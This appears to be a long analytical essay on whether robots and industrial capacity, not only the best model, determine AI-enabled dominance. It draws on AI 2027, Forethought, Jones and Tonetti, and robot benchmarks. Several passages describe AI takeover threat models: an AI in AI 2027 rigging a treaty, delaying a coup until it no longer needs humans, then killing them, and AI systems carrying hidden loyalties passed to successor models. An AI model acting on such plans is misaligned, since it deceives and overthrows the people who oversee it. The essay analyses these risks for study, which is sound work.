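# Physical automation and AI-enabled dominance: when robots, factories and weapons matter more than the best model

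## What stage models of AI power say, and where robots enter

AI-enabled dominance means a person, company, government or AI system using artificial intelligence to gain power that rivals can no longer effectively contest. Most writing on the subject describes a software race in which somebody builds the best model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT), the model speeds up work on the next one, and the lead grows until nobody can catch up. Physical automation, which means machines doing manufacturing, construction, transport, repair or fighting without human physical labor, comes late in these accounts because factories take years to build, while software can be copied in seconds.

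The order matters because a model runs on machines that people build, power, guard and repair. If those people can withhold their work, the owner of the best model is ahead but not yet dominant.

### Two senses of dominance

Dominance can exist inside a country or between countries, and either can exist without the other. Inside a country, it means one person or group holds power that the courts, legislature, voters and army can no longer check. Between countries, it means one state or bloc holds power that other states can no longer resist or deter. North Korea's ruling family dominates its own country and no other. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this large technological lead gave it neither kind of dominance. It did not rule its rivals, and it kept holding elections at home.

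In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which is now the usual term. An AI project has this advantage when its lead, in technology and in other respects, is large enough to let it achieve complete world domination, whether or not it chooses to do so. (RAND, an American research organisation, has a separate term, decisive economic advantage, for a regime in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower cannot catch up.) A faction could seize one country with no prospect of seizing the world, so an argument that AI makes coups easier does not by itself show that anyone will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

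### Stage models and the three feedback loops

In a stage model, the actor best placed to gain power changes as AI automates first AI research, then cognitive work in general, then physical work. The reasoning is roughly that each kind of work becomes cheap once AI can do it, so power moves to whoever owns what is still scarce. Such a model could be wrong about the order of automation or about whether owning what is scarce brings power.

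Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, worked out such a model in detail for Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. They start from an idea of the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The usual version has one feedback loop. They describe three:

- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and techniques that go into the next AI. The main delay is the training of a new model, which takes about three months.
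- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which design chips, make them, and build the machines that print them. Better chips run more and better AI. A factory can start on a new design within weeks, but printing as many chips as the world already has takes about a year on their rough estimate.
- In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, transport them, and build and run the chip factories. The extra chips run more AI, which designs better robots. The delay here is years, because that is how long a new factory takes.

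Robots enter only in chip production, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate that loop last. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can train on their own workflows and data. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on know-how passed from master to apprentice outside those companies. Chip production involves a huge variety of physical tasks, and AI has progressed relatively slowly in robotics.

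If AI systems supply all the research effort, whether each feedback loop accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times output doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ignoring training delays, an *r* of 1.2 means each doubling of software quality takes about 11% less time than the previous one, while an *r* of 0.4 means each takes nearly three times as long. The range includes values on both sides of 1, and they put the chance that software alone accelerates at about 50%. Adding chip technology raises the chance to about 75%, and adding chip production as well raises it to about 90%. Production helps so much because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as resources last, and any improvement in the robots then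 pushes *r* above 1. Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough and do not account for regulation or conflict.

The loops start in order and keep running together, so they yield three kinds of explosion, each with its own winners.

| Kind of explosion | Work that AI has automated | Who controls it | Countries likely to take part | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
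| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | The same owners, with indirect influence for the semiconductor supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Lower |
| Full-stack | AI research, chip research and the physical work of making chips | The same owners, the supply chain, and much of mining, construction and energy | United States and allies, China, the Gulf states, many others | Lowest |

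Power spreads out as the explosion reaches further into the physical world. In the software case, a single country or even a single company could pull very far ahead, and Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of the front-running project might then use AI to stage a coup. In the full-stack case, speed depends on an industrial base (the factories, machines, energy, materials, suppliers and skilled workers an actor can put to use) and on a government's willingness to allow construction. Davidson and colleagues expect this to favour countries like China and Saudi Arabia.

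I would not lean too hard on the last row of the table.

The model describes control over the next round of AI progress and includes robots only as builders of chip factories. Many countries could share in making chips while one of them gains combat robots.

The stages may also come close together. Davidson and colleagues find several paths plausible. On the "bumpy" path, the software explosion raises effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software) about a thousandfold and then slows, and a sluggish industrial phase follows. On the "rapid" path, it raises effective compute a millionfold or more, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip design and factory building, so the later explosions start fast before the software explosion has visibly run out. The bumpy path gives rivals with mines and factories time to respond, while the rapid path may let the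 front-runner keep its lead into the industrial phase.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives robots a larger part. It argues that the intelligence explosion dies down without them. Once everyone has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking every small decision, extra thinking loses its value and another AI chip earns less than it costs. Robots that can build factories, solar panels and more robots remove that limit and lead to an industrial explosion, in which growth speeds up because automated factories build more automated factories. The overview describes two camps of forecasters. The faster camp expects an intelligence explosion of 3 to 12 months, followed by the industrial one. The slower camp expects research, technology and industry to accelerate together over 5 to 20 years, driven mostly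 by chips and robots, which leaves little room for anyone to win on software alone.

### *AI 2027* as a software-first sequence

The faster camp's best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, to two alternative endings. The events below come from the "race" ending, which the team wrote first, as the outcome that seemed most plausible to them.

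In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human coders in March 2027, and by December it has one much better than the best human at every cognitive task. DeepCent, which runs on an earlier model stolen from OpenBrain, trails by two to three months through the autumn. In October, a joint committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using a model that safety researchers suspect of working against them. By December, that model's successor is advising cabinet officials and military leaders, and AI 2027 calls this "probably the last month" in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

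Robots play no part until 2028, when both countries set up special economic zones for new factories. The AI runs construction there using AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work under detailed instructions from AI systems, sent to their smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. By late 2029 people realise that they are obsolete, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost all of them.

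By the time robots appear in the story, no human controls the AI. OpenBrain's model lead (the time by which its best system is ahead of its rivals' best) never turns into American dominance over China. Both countries arm, and in 2029 they sign a deal that their AIs have rigged to favour themselves. Physical automation also determines when the AI takes the final step. In December 2027 it holds back from an open coup because humans could probably still "pull the plug". *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the AI waits until 2030 because by then it has automated enough of the economy to survive without people. Humans could still refuse the AI for some time after December 2027, but they don't, because its advice is good and following it is profitable.

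The same post also considers what happens if the AI does obey its makers. By default, power then concentrates in a double-digit number of technology magnates and members of the US executive branch, who are too divided to impose a crushing dictatorship. This would be close to dominance within a country.

The sequence depends on a distinction Alexander draws in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Some bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, hold back AI progress, while others, such as regulation and factory construction times, hold back the automation of the economy. A software-first explosion has to get past only the first kind, since automated AI research can proceed without new car plants.

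The *AI 2027* team has graded its scenario against events, and the grades have risen. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found quantitative progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. At 75%, a company would have an AI that it valued above its whole staff of human software engineers by mid-2027, a few months behind the scenario. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) considered an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months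 ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance at somewhat under 50%.

The November figure is one measure at one company, and it rests partly on a guess, so it does not replace the broader August grade. The grades so far also cover only the software half of the scenario: coding benchmarks, the length of tasks AI can complete, revenue and computing power. The scenario does not expect the robots until 2028. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found the top American companies zero to two months apart, where the scenario had rivals three to nine months behind. A shorter lead gives the leading company less time to turn it into an advantage that rivals cannot undo. As far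 as the group could tell, China had also not merged its AI companies into one national effort by August 2026, which the scenario had placed in the middle of that year.

### The claim to test, and the robotics lag

All this suggests that physical automation is a separate and later condition for dominance. Until an actor meets it, the people who supply labour and control factories and weapons can refuse to cooperate. Technicians can stop servicing a data centre, a grid operator can cut its power, soldiers can disobey orders, and a foreign supplier can withhold the machines that print chips.

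A research note, *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, similarly argues that AI systems today can cause physical harm mostly through humans, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to agree. It cites the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that an AI takeover can last only if the AI is self-sufficient, because an AI that attacks the people who maintain its hardware undermines its own survival.

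Cotra's argument is about AI systems acting for themselves, and it applies only partly to human actors. A government with the best model already has workers, factories and an army, so a lack of robots limits it against another state only to the extent that the other state has more of these things or can defend what it has. The heads of a company, or a faction within a government, need thousands of soldiers, engineers and officials to go along with them, and capable robots would remove that need. The claim therefore seems stronger for dominance inside a country than for dominance between countries.

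It could fail in either case. People may be able to refuse but not do so, as in *AI 2027*, where workers pour into the zones for the salaries. Some harms also require little physical labour. According to the robotics note, a system able to attack world leaders, or to run a biological laboratory by itself, could be catastrophic even without anything close to a robot army. A credible threat of destruction might make people obey, though destroying things is not the same as ruling. People might also have too little time to organise a refusal while it is still possible.

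That period is the robotics lag, the time between AI that can do most cognitive work and robots that do most physical work at scale. Its first part, the capability lag, lasts until robots can do most physical tasks reliably. Its second part, the build-out lag, is the time it then takes to make enough capable robots and factories to matter.

```
A                          B                          C
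|------ capability lag ----|------ build-out lag -----|

A: AI can do most cognitive work
B: robots can do most physical tasks reliably
C: there are enough robots and factories to matter
```

In *AI 2027*, A falls in the second half of 2027 and C around the end of 2029, so the whole lag is a little over two years. The scenario gives no date for B. A slow forecast can also have a short lag. If cognitive automation takes fifteen years, robots may keep pace with it, and A and C could end up close together.

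The two parts favour different actors. The capability lag is mostly a research problem that a better model can help solve, and others can then buy, copy or steal the solution, or invent it independently. The build-out lag depends on plants, energy, materials and suppliers, so it will differ from country to country, and a large industrial base shortens it in ways a better model can only partly match. The two lags can also overlap, since a firm or state willing to gamble could start converting factories before B arrives.

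"Most physical work" is also a high threshold. An actor that only wants to guard its data centres or win one particular war needs to automate a much narrower set of tasks, and could do so well before C.

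## What the best model can do without robots

Suppose one actor enters the robotics lag ahead of everyone else. It has a model that can do most cognitive work, in as many copies as its chips can run, but it has the same mines, factories, lorries and soldiers as the day before. Its power then depends on how far extra cognitive work can make up for a fixed amount of physical work, and on whether it can use the model to gain control of other people's physical work by instructing, paying, persuading, hacking or ruling them.

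### Why unlimited thinking does not give unlimited output

An architect who can draw a thousand plans a day will not get a thousand houses out of a crew that can build one. Better plans help the crew waste less, but the thousandth plan helps far less than the first. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how readily producers replace one input with another when their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and production needs both.

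The standard production function for two such inputs, here cognitive work *C* and physical work *P* with equal shares, is

```
Y = [0.5 × C^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5 × P^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))
```

At σ = 0.5 all the exponents equal −1, which leaves

```
Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)
```

The table starts with one unit of each input. Its last column gives the share of income that cognitive work earns if its sellers compete with one another.

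| Cognitive work *C* | Physical work *P* | Output *Y* | Income share of cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
| unlimited | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| unlimited | 2 | 4 | 0% |

As *C* grows, 0.5/*C* approaches zero and *Y* approaches 2*P*. Infinite cognition therefore doubles output once, and after that output grows only as fast as physical work does. Physical work is the weak link in this economy, a necessary task that limits total output because AI has not sped it up.

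The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend this from two inputs to a whole economy of tasks. If AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that now make up a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

```
(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))
```

Setting *s* to one half and σ to 0.5 gives the doubling above. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3. For cognitive work as a whole, they use a share of one third, because labour earns about two thirds of GDP and they assume half of that pays for cognitive tasks. At their baseline of σ = 0.3, infinite productivity at all of those tasks raises GDP by 18%. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

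Much therefore depends on σ. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti argue for 0.5 or lower, because studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly find values around 0.5. They also cite computers, whose share of US business income rose to about 4.3% in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. Falling prices outweighed rising quantities, as expected when σ is below 1. But this evidence comes from a world in which humans did the planning. A far better planner might find ways to make the same goods with less physical work, which would raise σ above anything in the historical record, though nobody can measure that yet.

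The figures are also still changing. Jones and Tonetti mark their March 2026 draft as preliminary, and it lowered σ to 0.3 from 0.5 in the January draft. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". Freezing the set of automated tasks at its 1950 state eliminates 87% of later US productivity growth in the March draft and more than 100% in the January draft. In both drafts, growth came mostly from moving more tasks to machines, and better machines on the same tasks added little.

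They also simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, US incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be under constant growth. If every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Slides that Jones (2026) presented in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, put growth in the fast case at 13% by 2040, so the estimate changed by a third in about a month of revision.

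Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, still finds this too slow and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around the end of this decade. Energy and similar limits would then replace labour as the constraint. This disagreement is about when the robots will arrive, and it doesn't change the formula for the years before then, which are the years that matter here.

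A fairer complaint is that the static formula holds everything else fixed. If AI takes over all cognitive work, the people who used to do it can move to physical work, and *P* rises. The formula also measures output, and an actor can gain power without producing anything. Jones notes that weak links may bring the risks of AI sooner even as they delay its benefits, because damage to a single link can do great harm. A model holder could try to raise physical output through the workers it has, or to take control of what other people produce.

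### AI-directed human labour

A model can raise physical output without robots by instructing human workers, as *AI 2027* imagines. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes an AI that watches each job through cameras and microphones and gives advice in real time. It uses the same data to redesign processes across a factory or an industry, and it coordinates many people on one project, adjusting the plan as they work. This needs only cognitive advances, so it could start well before capable robots exist. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors to estimate that it would raise physical output about tenfold.

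| Factor | Estimate | What it rests on | Where it is soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2× | Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5–2 times the average | Some of the gap is strength, dexterity and practice, which instructions cannot pass on |
| Better-run organisations | about 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm | Top firms may also have better machines, sites and staff, so this overlaps with the worker factor |
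| More manual workers | about 2× | People move to manual jobs once AI does their cognitive ones | No study stands behind it, and the newcomers need training, tools and somewhere to work |

The product is twelve, which they round to ten. They call the piece a rough research note and say they are uncertain about the size of each gain. They add that the total could be higher, since AI might make workers better than today's best workers.

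The bigger problem is that the estimate treats workers as the only input. A car plant with twice the staff does not make twice the cars unless it also gets more presses, steel and power. The formula above shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose better workers and more workers together supply four times as much effective labour, while machines and materials stay the same. If each side has half the weight and σ is 0.5, output rises to 1.6 times its original level instead of four. If better organisation then triples the output from all inputs, the total is a little under five times the original level. If it raises that output only 1.5 times, the total is 2.4. Running extra shifts would push these figures up, since many machines stand idle at night. A gain of two to five times would still be enormous by any historical standard and very valuable to a country at war.

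This route needs more cooperation than any other, because workers can strike, work slowly, or refuse to wear the headset. Their bargaining position may improve for a while. Jones observes that weak links are the source of scarcity and so earn high returns, and when thinking is nearly free, the scarce people are those who can wire a building or repair a pump. Davidson and Hadshar's third factor would weaken that position, because a flood of former office workers, each competent after a week of AI instruction, would make individual manual workers much easier to replace. Loaders and pickers could probably still stop production, but only by acting together. Workers in trades that depend on manual skill would keep their leverage longest.

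The gain happens once, and then the limits of human bodies prevent further increases. Rivals can copy it, since it needs a good model and ordinary phones. It multiplies a country's existing industrial base, so once a rival has a comparable model, the side with more factories and workers gains more. The owner of the best model has a head start equal to the months a rival's model takes to catch up, minus the time it takes to retrain millions of people.

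### Buying factories

A developer could use its earnings to buy industrial capacity, but those earnings are still small next to the industry. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, took its late-September figure from unnamed sources, so it is uncertain. The World Bank puts the value added by manufacturing worldwide at roughly $16 trillion a year, so OpenAI's revenue is less than 0.5% of it. Forethought cites official US data in which American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (its note misprints both as billions). Even if OpenAI spent all its revenue on factories, it could buy just over 1% of that capital a year.

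OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, and the figure has more than tripled since then. If it tripled every year from here, it would pass the value added of all US manufacturing in a little over three years. A company growing at that rate could also borrow and pay with its own shares, so its revenue understates what it can buy.

The last column of the table above suggests why it may not keep tripling. When cognitive work is a hundred times more plentiful and physical work is not, competing sellers of cognitive work earn 1% of income. Like computer makers since 2000, they would supply something that everybody uses more of and pays less for. A monopolist could avoid this by limiting supply, or by keeping its model to itself and using it to run its own firms better than anyone else's. Either would require a long lead in models, but the AI Futures Project's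 August count had the top American companies zero to two months apart.

Even a successful buyer depends on other people. Owners have to sell, competition authorities have to approve the deal, and the factory's staff have to keep coming to work. Above all, courts and police have to enforce the buyer's ownership. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the record share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was to start, and the wealth of its founder, Jack Ma, gave him no way to resist.

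Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with two colleagues, takes seriously the opposite case, in which a company boss with a near-monopoly on AI could build broad industrial dominance and quickly convert it into military force when the government tried to break the company up. In its illustrative scenario, however, general-purpose robots have replaced all the company's employees. Without them, the boss would have to ask thousands of engineers and machinists to build an illegal arsenal, and any of them could tell a journalist. Buying up industry looks like a way to become very rich and influential, and to own a great deal when the robots arrive, but by itself it does not protect the owner from a determined government.

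### Persuasion and hacking

Persuasion gets people to cooperate by changing what they want. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Earlier worries about AI persuasion had rested mostly on speculation.

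Persuading someone to obey an unlawful order is much harder than persuading them to donate money. A donor risks a few pounds and answers to nobody, while an officer who moves troops against parliament risks prison and is watched by other officers. Voters also hear from other sources, and if several parties have comparable models, their persuasion partly cancels out, as advertising does. Persuasion is most worrying where one side has the more persuasive model and also controls the channels of communication. A ruling party with exclusive use of the best model might lawfully win election after election, and the people it persuaded would see no reason to refuse to cooperate. How long that would last is unclear, since persuaded people can change their minds when prices rise or a war goes badly, and no experiment has run for years.

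Hacking is different because it does not need anyone's consent. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could carry out multi-stage attacks and could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and restricted access to its own staff and a small group of outside organisations. Companies that run important infrastructure, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, got access so they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar model.

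An attacker with a capability like that could stop payments, disrupt a power grid or steal plans without anyone's cooperation. Engineers could resist only afterwards, by disconnecting machines, restoring backups and running things by hand. Breaking a grid is also much easier than operating one, and an attacker who wants to supply electricity on its own terms still needs the grid's engineers to keep working. An intrusion also loses value as defenders find and fix the flaw, which happens sooner when they rush to repair weaknesses with the same model.

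A short disruption could still matter a great deal at a moment such as a disputed election or the first hours of a coup. Hacking would then support some other bid for power. Forethought also describes hacking as a direct route to a coup, by seizing control of a military's own machines, but says this would require automated weapons that are more autonomous and widespread than today's.

The restrictions on Mythos also meant that a private company, Anthropic, chose who could defend themselves first. By most accounts it chose sensibly. But a handful of executives had something that other people wanted and could not get, and someone planning a coup would want to be one of those executives.

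### Taking over a state that already has soldiers

All of this assumes an actor outside the institutions that command physical force. A head of state is already inside them. So are senior officers, and neither needs a robot army to have an army. Forethought's report on coups identifies three risk factors that AI would add:

- **Singular loyalty.** Officials and soldiers are people whose allegiance a leader has to earn. An AI workforce could obey one person or a small group by design.
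- **Secret loyalty.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Once one generation of internal systems has a hidden loyalty, it can pass the loyalty to the next.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of models far better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

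The report's dramatic scenarios mostly involve combat robots, and its definition of advanced AI includes the ability to control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. But one section covers conventional coups and democratic backsliding, which don't require military AI. In backsliding, a head of state removes checks on their power from within the system, in extreme cases until none remain.

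More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, so coups can succeed without automation. Forethought argues that AI would help in several ways. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce tax, planning or licensing law in full against opponents only. AI systems that follow orders could replace officials who now delay, refuse or leak, which would be most damaging in bodies that exist to check the leader, such as electoral commissions. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens' prosperity, much as oil states do. Coups also tend to succeed when everyone believes they are succeeding. In one scenario, plotters hack the AI system that most officers use for advice and have it tell them all at once that the coup has broad support. Forethought argues for and illustrates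 these effects but does not measure them, and says they would need AI much more advanced than the systems of early 2025.

Nothing in that list requires a robot. Much of what a modern state does to keep control is office work, such as reading messages, keeping files, deciding whom to audit, drafting decrees and writing the news. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if such systems are then as efficient as the brain. That would be enough to assign one to every officer, judge and journalist in a large country. Human soldiers, police and workers would keep doing their current jobs, but they would be watched more closely and have less chance to share what they know with each other.

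So it is quite possible that capturing a state makes robots unnecessary for dominance. The simplest evidence is that dictators have ruled for decades without them. Stalin had dominance inside his own country, and North Korea's Kim family has it now. These cases contradict the claim that nobody can achieve dominance before physical automation.

One objection is that soldiers can refuse to go along with capture. According to Forethought, coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. In August 1991, the Soviet coup plotters included the vice-president, the head of the KGB and the ministers of defence and the interior. On paper, they controlled nearly every armed institution in the country. But officers of the elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup was over within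 three days. A better adviser might have told the plotters which units to avoid, or not to try at all, but it could not have stormed the building for them.

In the gradual version, a leader wins elections, replaces officials one at a time and always has a legal argument, so the leader never gives the order that soldiers might refuse. People who would have refused the whole sequence accept each step because it looks too small to resist. AI seems likely to help most here, because the work is legal, clerical and political and the person doing it already holds office. Soldiers can still refuse at the end, but they would be refusing a government that has won its elections and that the courts have found no fault with.

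Such power would still depend on keeping enough armed people satisfied, and autocrats often lose office to their own generals and ministers. Even perfect surveillance would not remove this dependence, since a general who commands the palace guard is more dangerous the more the ruler needs him. Forethought notes that with full automation a new ruler could replace even loyal supporters, which would make the ruler's hold on power more stable than any before. Without robots, the ruler could replace the clerks and propagandists but would still have to share power with the people who carry the guns. Dominance of this kind could last a lifetime, as it has for several autocrats, but it has to be maintained and usually runs into trouble over the succession.

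The advantage also goes to different people than in a software race. A president or chief of staff already holds the office, which is the scarce thing, and can rent any model that is good enough and does what they ask. The head of an AI company has the model but not the office. Before robots arrive, that person needs an ally in government or a hidden loyalty in the systems the government uses, and a few police officers can end an attempt to seize power with an arrest. This is one reason Forethought wants militaries to buy from several suppliers and models to refuse to help with coups. Such refusals would restore some of the resistance that human clerks used to provide.

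Capturing a state also brings control of its factories, workers and army, so it is by far the quickest way for someone who leads in AI but owns no industry to gain an industrial base. But a coup in Washington, for example, would leave Shanghai's shipyards intact. How much the captured base is worth against another country's depends on its size and on what the other country's models can do.

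## How far robots lag behind AI software

How long rulers and AI companies will still need soldiers and technicians depends first on the capability lag. Strictly speaking, that lag has not begun, because no AI can yet do most cognitive work. For now, researchers can measure how well robots work and study why they don't work better. The reasons matter more than the size of the gap, because some problems would take longer to fix than others. If robots mainly lack good control, a much better AI could supply it quickly, whereas gears that wear out and fingers that cannot feel would take longer.

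### How robot foundation models work

Most factory robots run without any AI. An engineer programs an arm to weld one joint on one car frame, and the arm repeats that motion thousands of times. A robot foundation model replaces the program with a neural network. Developers train the network on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, then usually adapt it to a particular job. The most common type, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Nvidia's GR00T is one. Google also works on general-purpose robot models, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists its Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

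Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one such model in detail. They work at Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up that builds models to run on many different robots. π0.7 has about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes it small next to a leading chatbot. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, photograph the scene. The model also receives the angles of the robot's joints and a few seconds of earlier images.
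2. A person or a second model supplies the task ("clean the kitchen") and the current step ("open the fridge door").
3. If the developers switch this option on, an image generator draws how the scene should look a few seconds later, which gives the model a picture to aim at.
4. The largest part of the network, which Google had already trained on images and text, interprets all of this. A smaller part starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 consecutive motor commands.
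5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the cycle starts again with fresh images.

Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so each plan covers one second of movement, and the model replaces it after about a third or half of a second.

Robot models learn mostly by imitation. A person operates the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and every joint movement, and the model learns to predict the person's next movements from the images. Ai and colleagues add public robot datasets, web images and text, first-person videos filmed by people, and recordings of robots' own attempts, including failures. A model trained on failures would normally learn to repeat them, so the developers label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is in use, they ask the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. In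 a test on folding laundry, the model trained with labels kept improving as they added lower-quality recordings, while one trained without labels could get worse.

Other companies use different data. Skild AI trains on huge numbers of simulated robots of different shapes, and 1X starts from a model that generates video and derives the robot's actions from that video.

### What robots can do in 2026

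*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) is the most useful independent assessment. It was written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Rivière and Denain graded the best robot of any shape they could find for each of 14 tasks, excluding robots that follow a script or a remote operator.

| Grade in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
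| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Taking a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking and placing mixed items in a warehouse; inspecting things under water |

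Robots do well where small errors are harmless or where engineers can arrange the space around the machine. A delivery robot can stray 10 centimetres off course and still arrive, but a gripper that is 10 centimetres off misses the glass. Construction sites and repair jobs offer neither advantage. No robot had attempted the full cable task, which is close to what a data-centre technician does when a server fails. That work is especially important to anyone who wants to run AI without other people's consent.

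Robots succeed less often in unfamiliar conditions. According to Ai and colleagues, the robot model π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or on a robot that has never done the task. It wiped a pair of headphones without any training on that job. When simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it failed, because the job has several stages and takes up to five minutes. It succeeded when a person talked it through each step, and the team then trained a second model on those instructions to replace the person. The researchers acknowledge that the "new" tasks may not be entirely new to the model, since their dataset is so large that it may contain related skills they don't know about.

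Success rates from different laboratories are hard to compare. *WLA³* (2026) reports that π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, succeeded about 66% of the time on six tasks after changes to the lighting, background and object positions, against 81.9% for the developers' own model. In *LM-X* (2026), a different team tested π0.5 on seven tasks across four kinds of robot, and it succeeded only 36.4% of the time, against 73.5% for that team's own model. Both teams gave every model extra training on the test tasks beforehand. The samples are also small. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports a 92.5% success rate on short, familiar tasks, with ten attempts at each, so one failure lowers a task's score by ten points.

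Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed does five hours of human work, which is less than one shift but may still be worth paying for. In the best endurance record in their report, a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. DYNA puts this at about 60% of human speed, but the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which implies that a person takes about a minute, a slow pace for folding a napkin.

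Robots doing less uniform work still need people on call. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a trial in which a robot at a commercial laundry ran by itself 92% of the time. If several such robots never needed help at the same time, one remote operator could look after about twelve of them. That would save a lot of labour, but the operator could still refuse to work.

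OSWorld, which tests AI agents on tasks on an ordinary computer, is a rough counterpart for software. The best agent completed about 12% of the tasks when researchers released the test in 2024. By the spring of 2026 the figure was 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance, according to Arahi AI (2026), a software vendor summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports from the same index that robots were still failing about 88% of household tasks.

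Robots are now at the 12% that computer agents had reached two years earlier. The matching scores don't establish a two-year gap, because the tasks differ and robots may not improve at the same rate. A company can run a thousand copies of a computer desktop overnight, but not a thousand kitchens. The spring figure also understates what AI software can do now, since by August researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

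### Humanoid robots in factories

A factory manager wants to know how many parts a robot moves per shift and how often somebody has to step in. There is little public evidence of either for humanoids, and a demonstration shows only that a robot can do something on camera.

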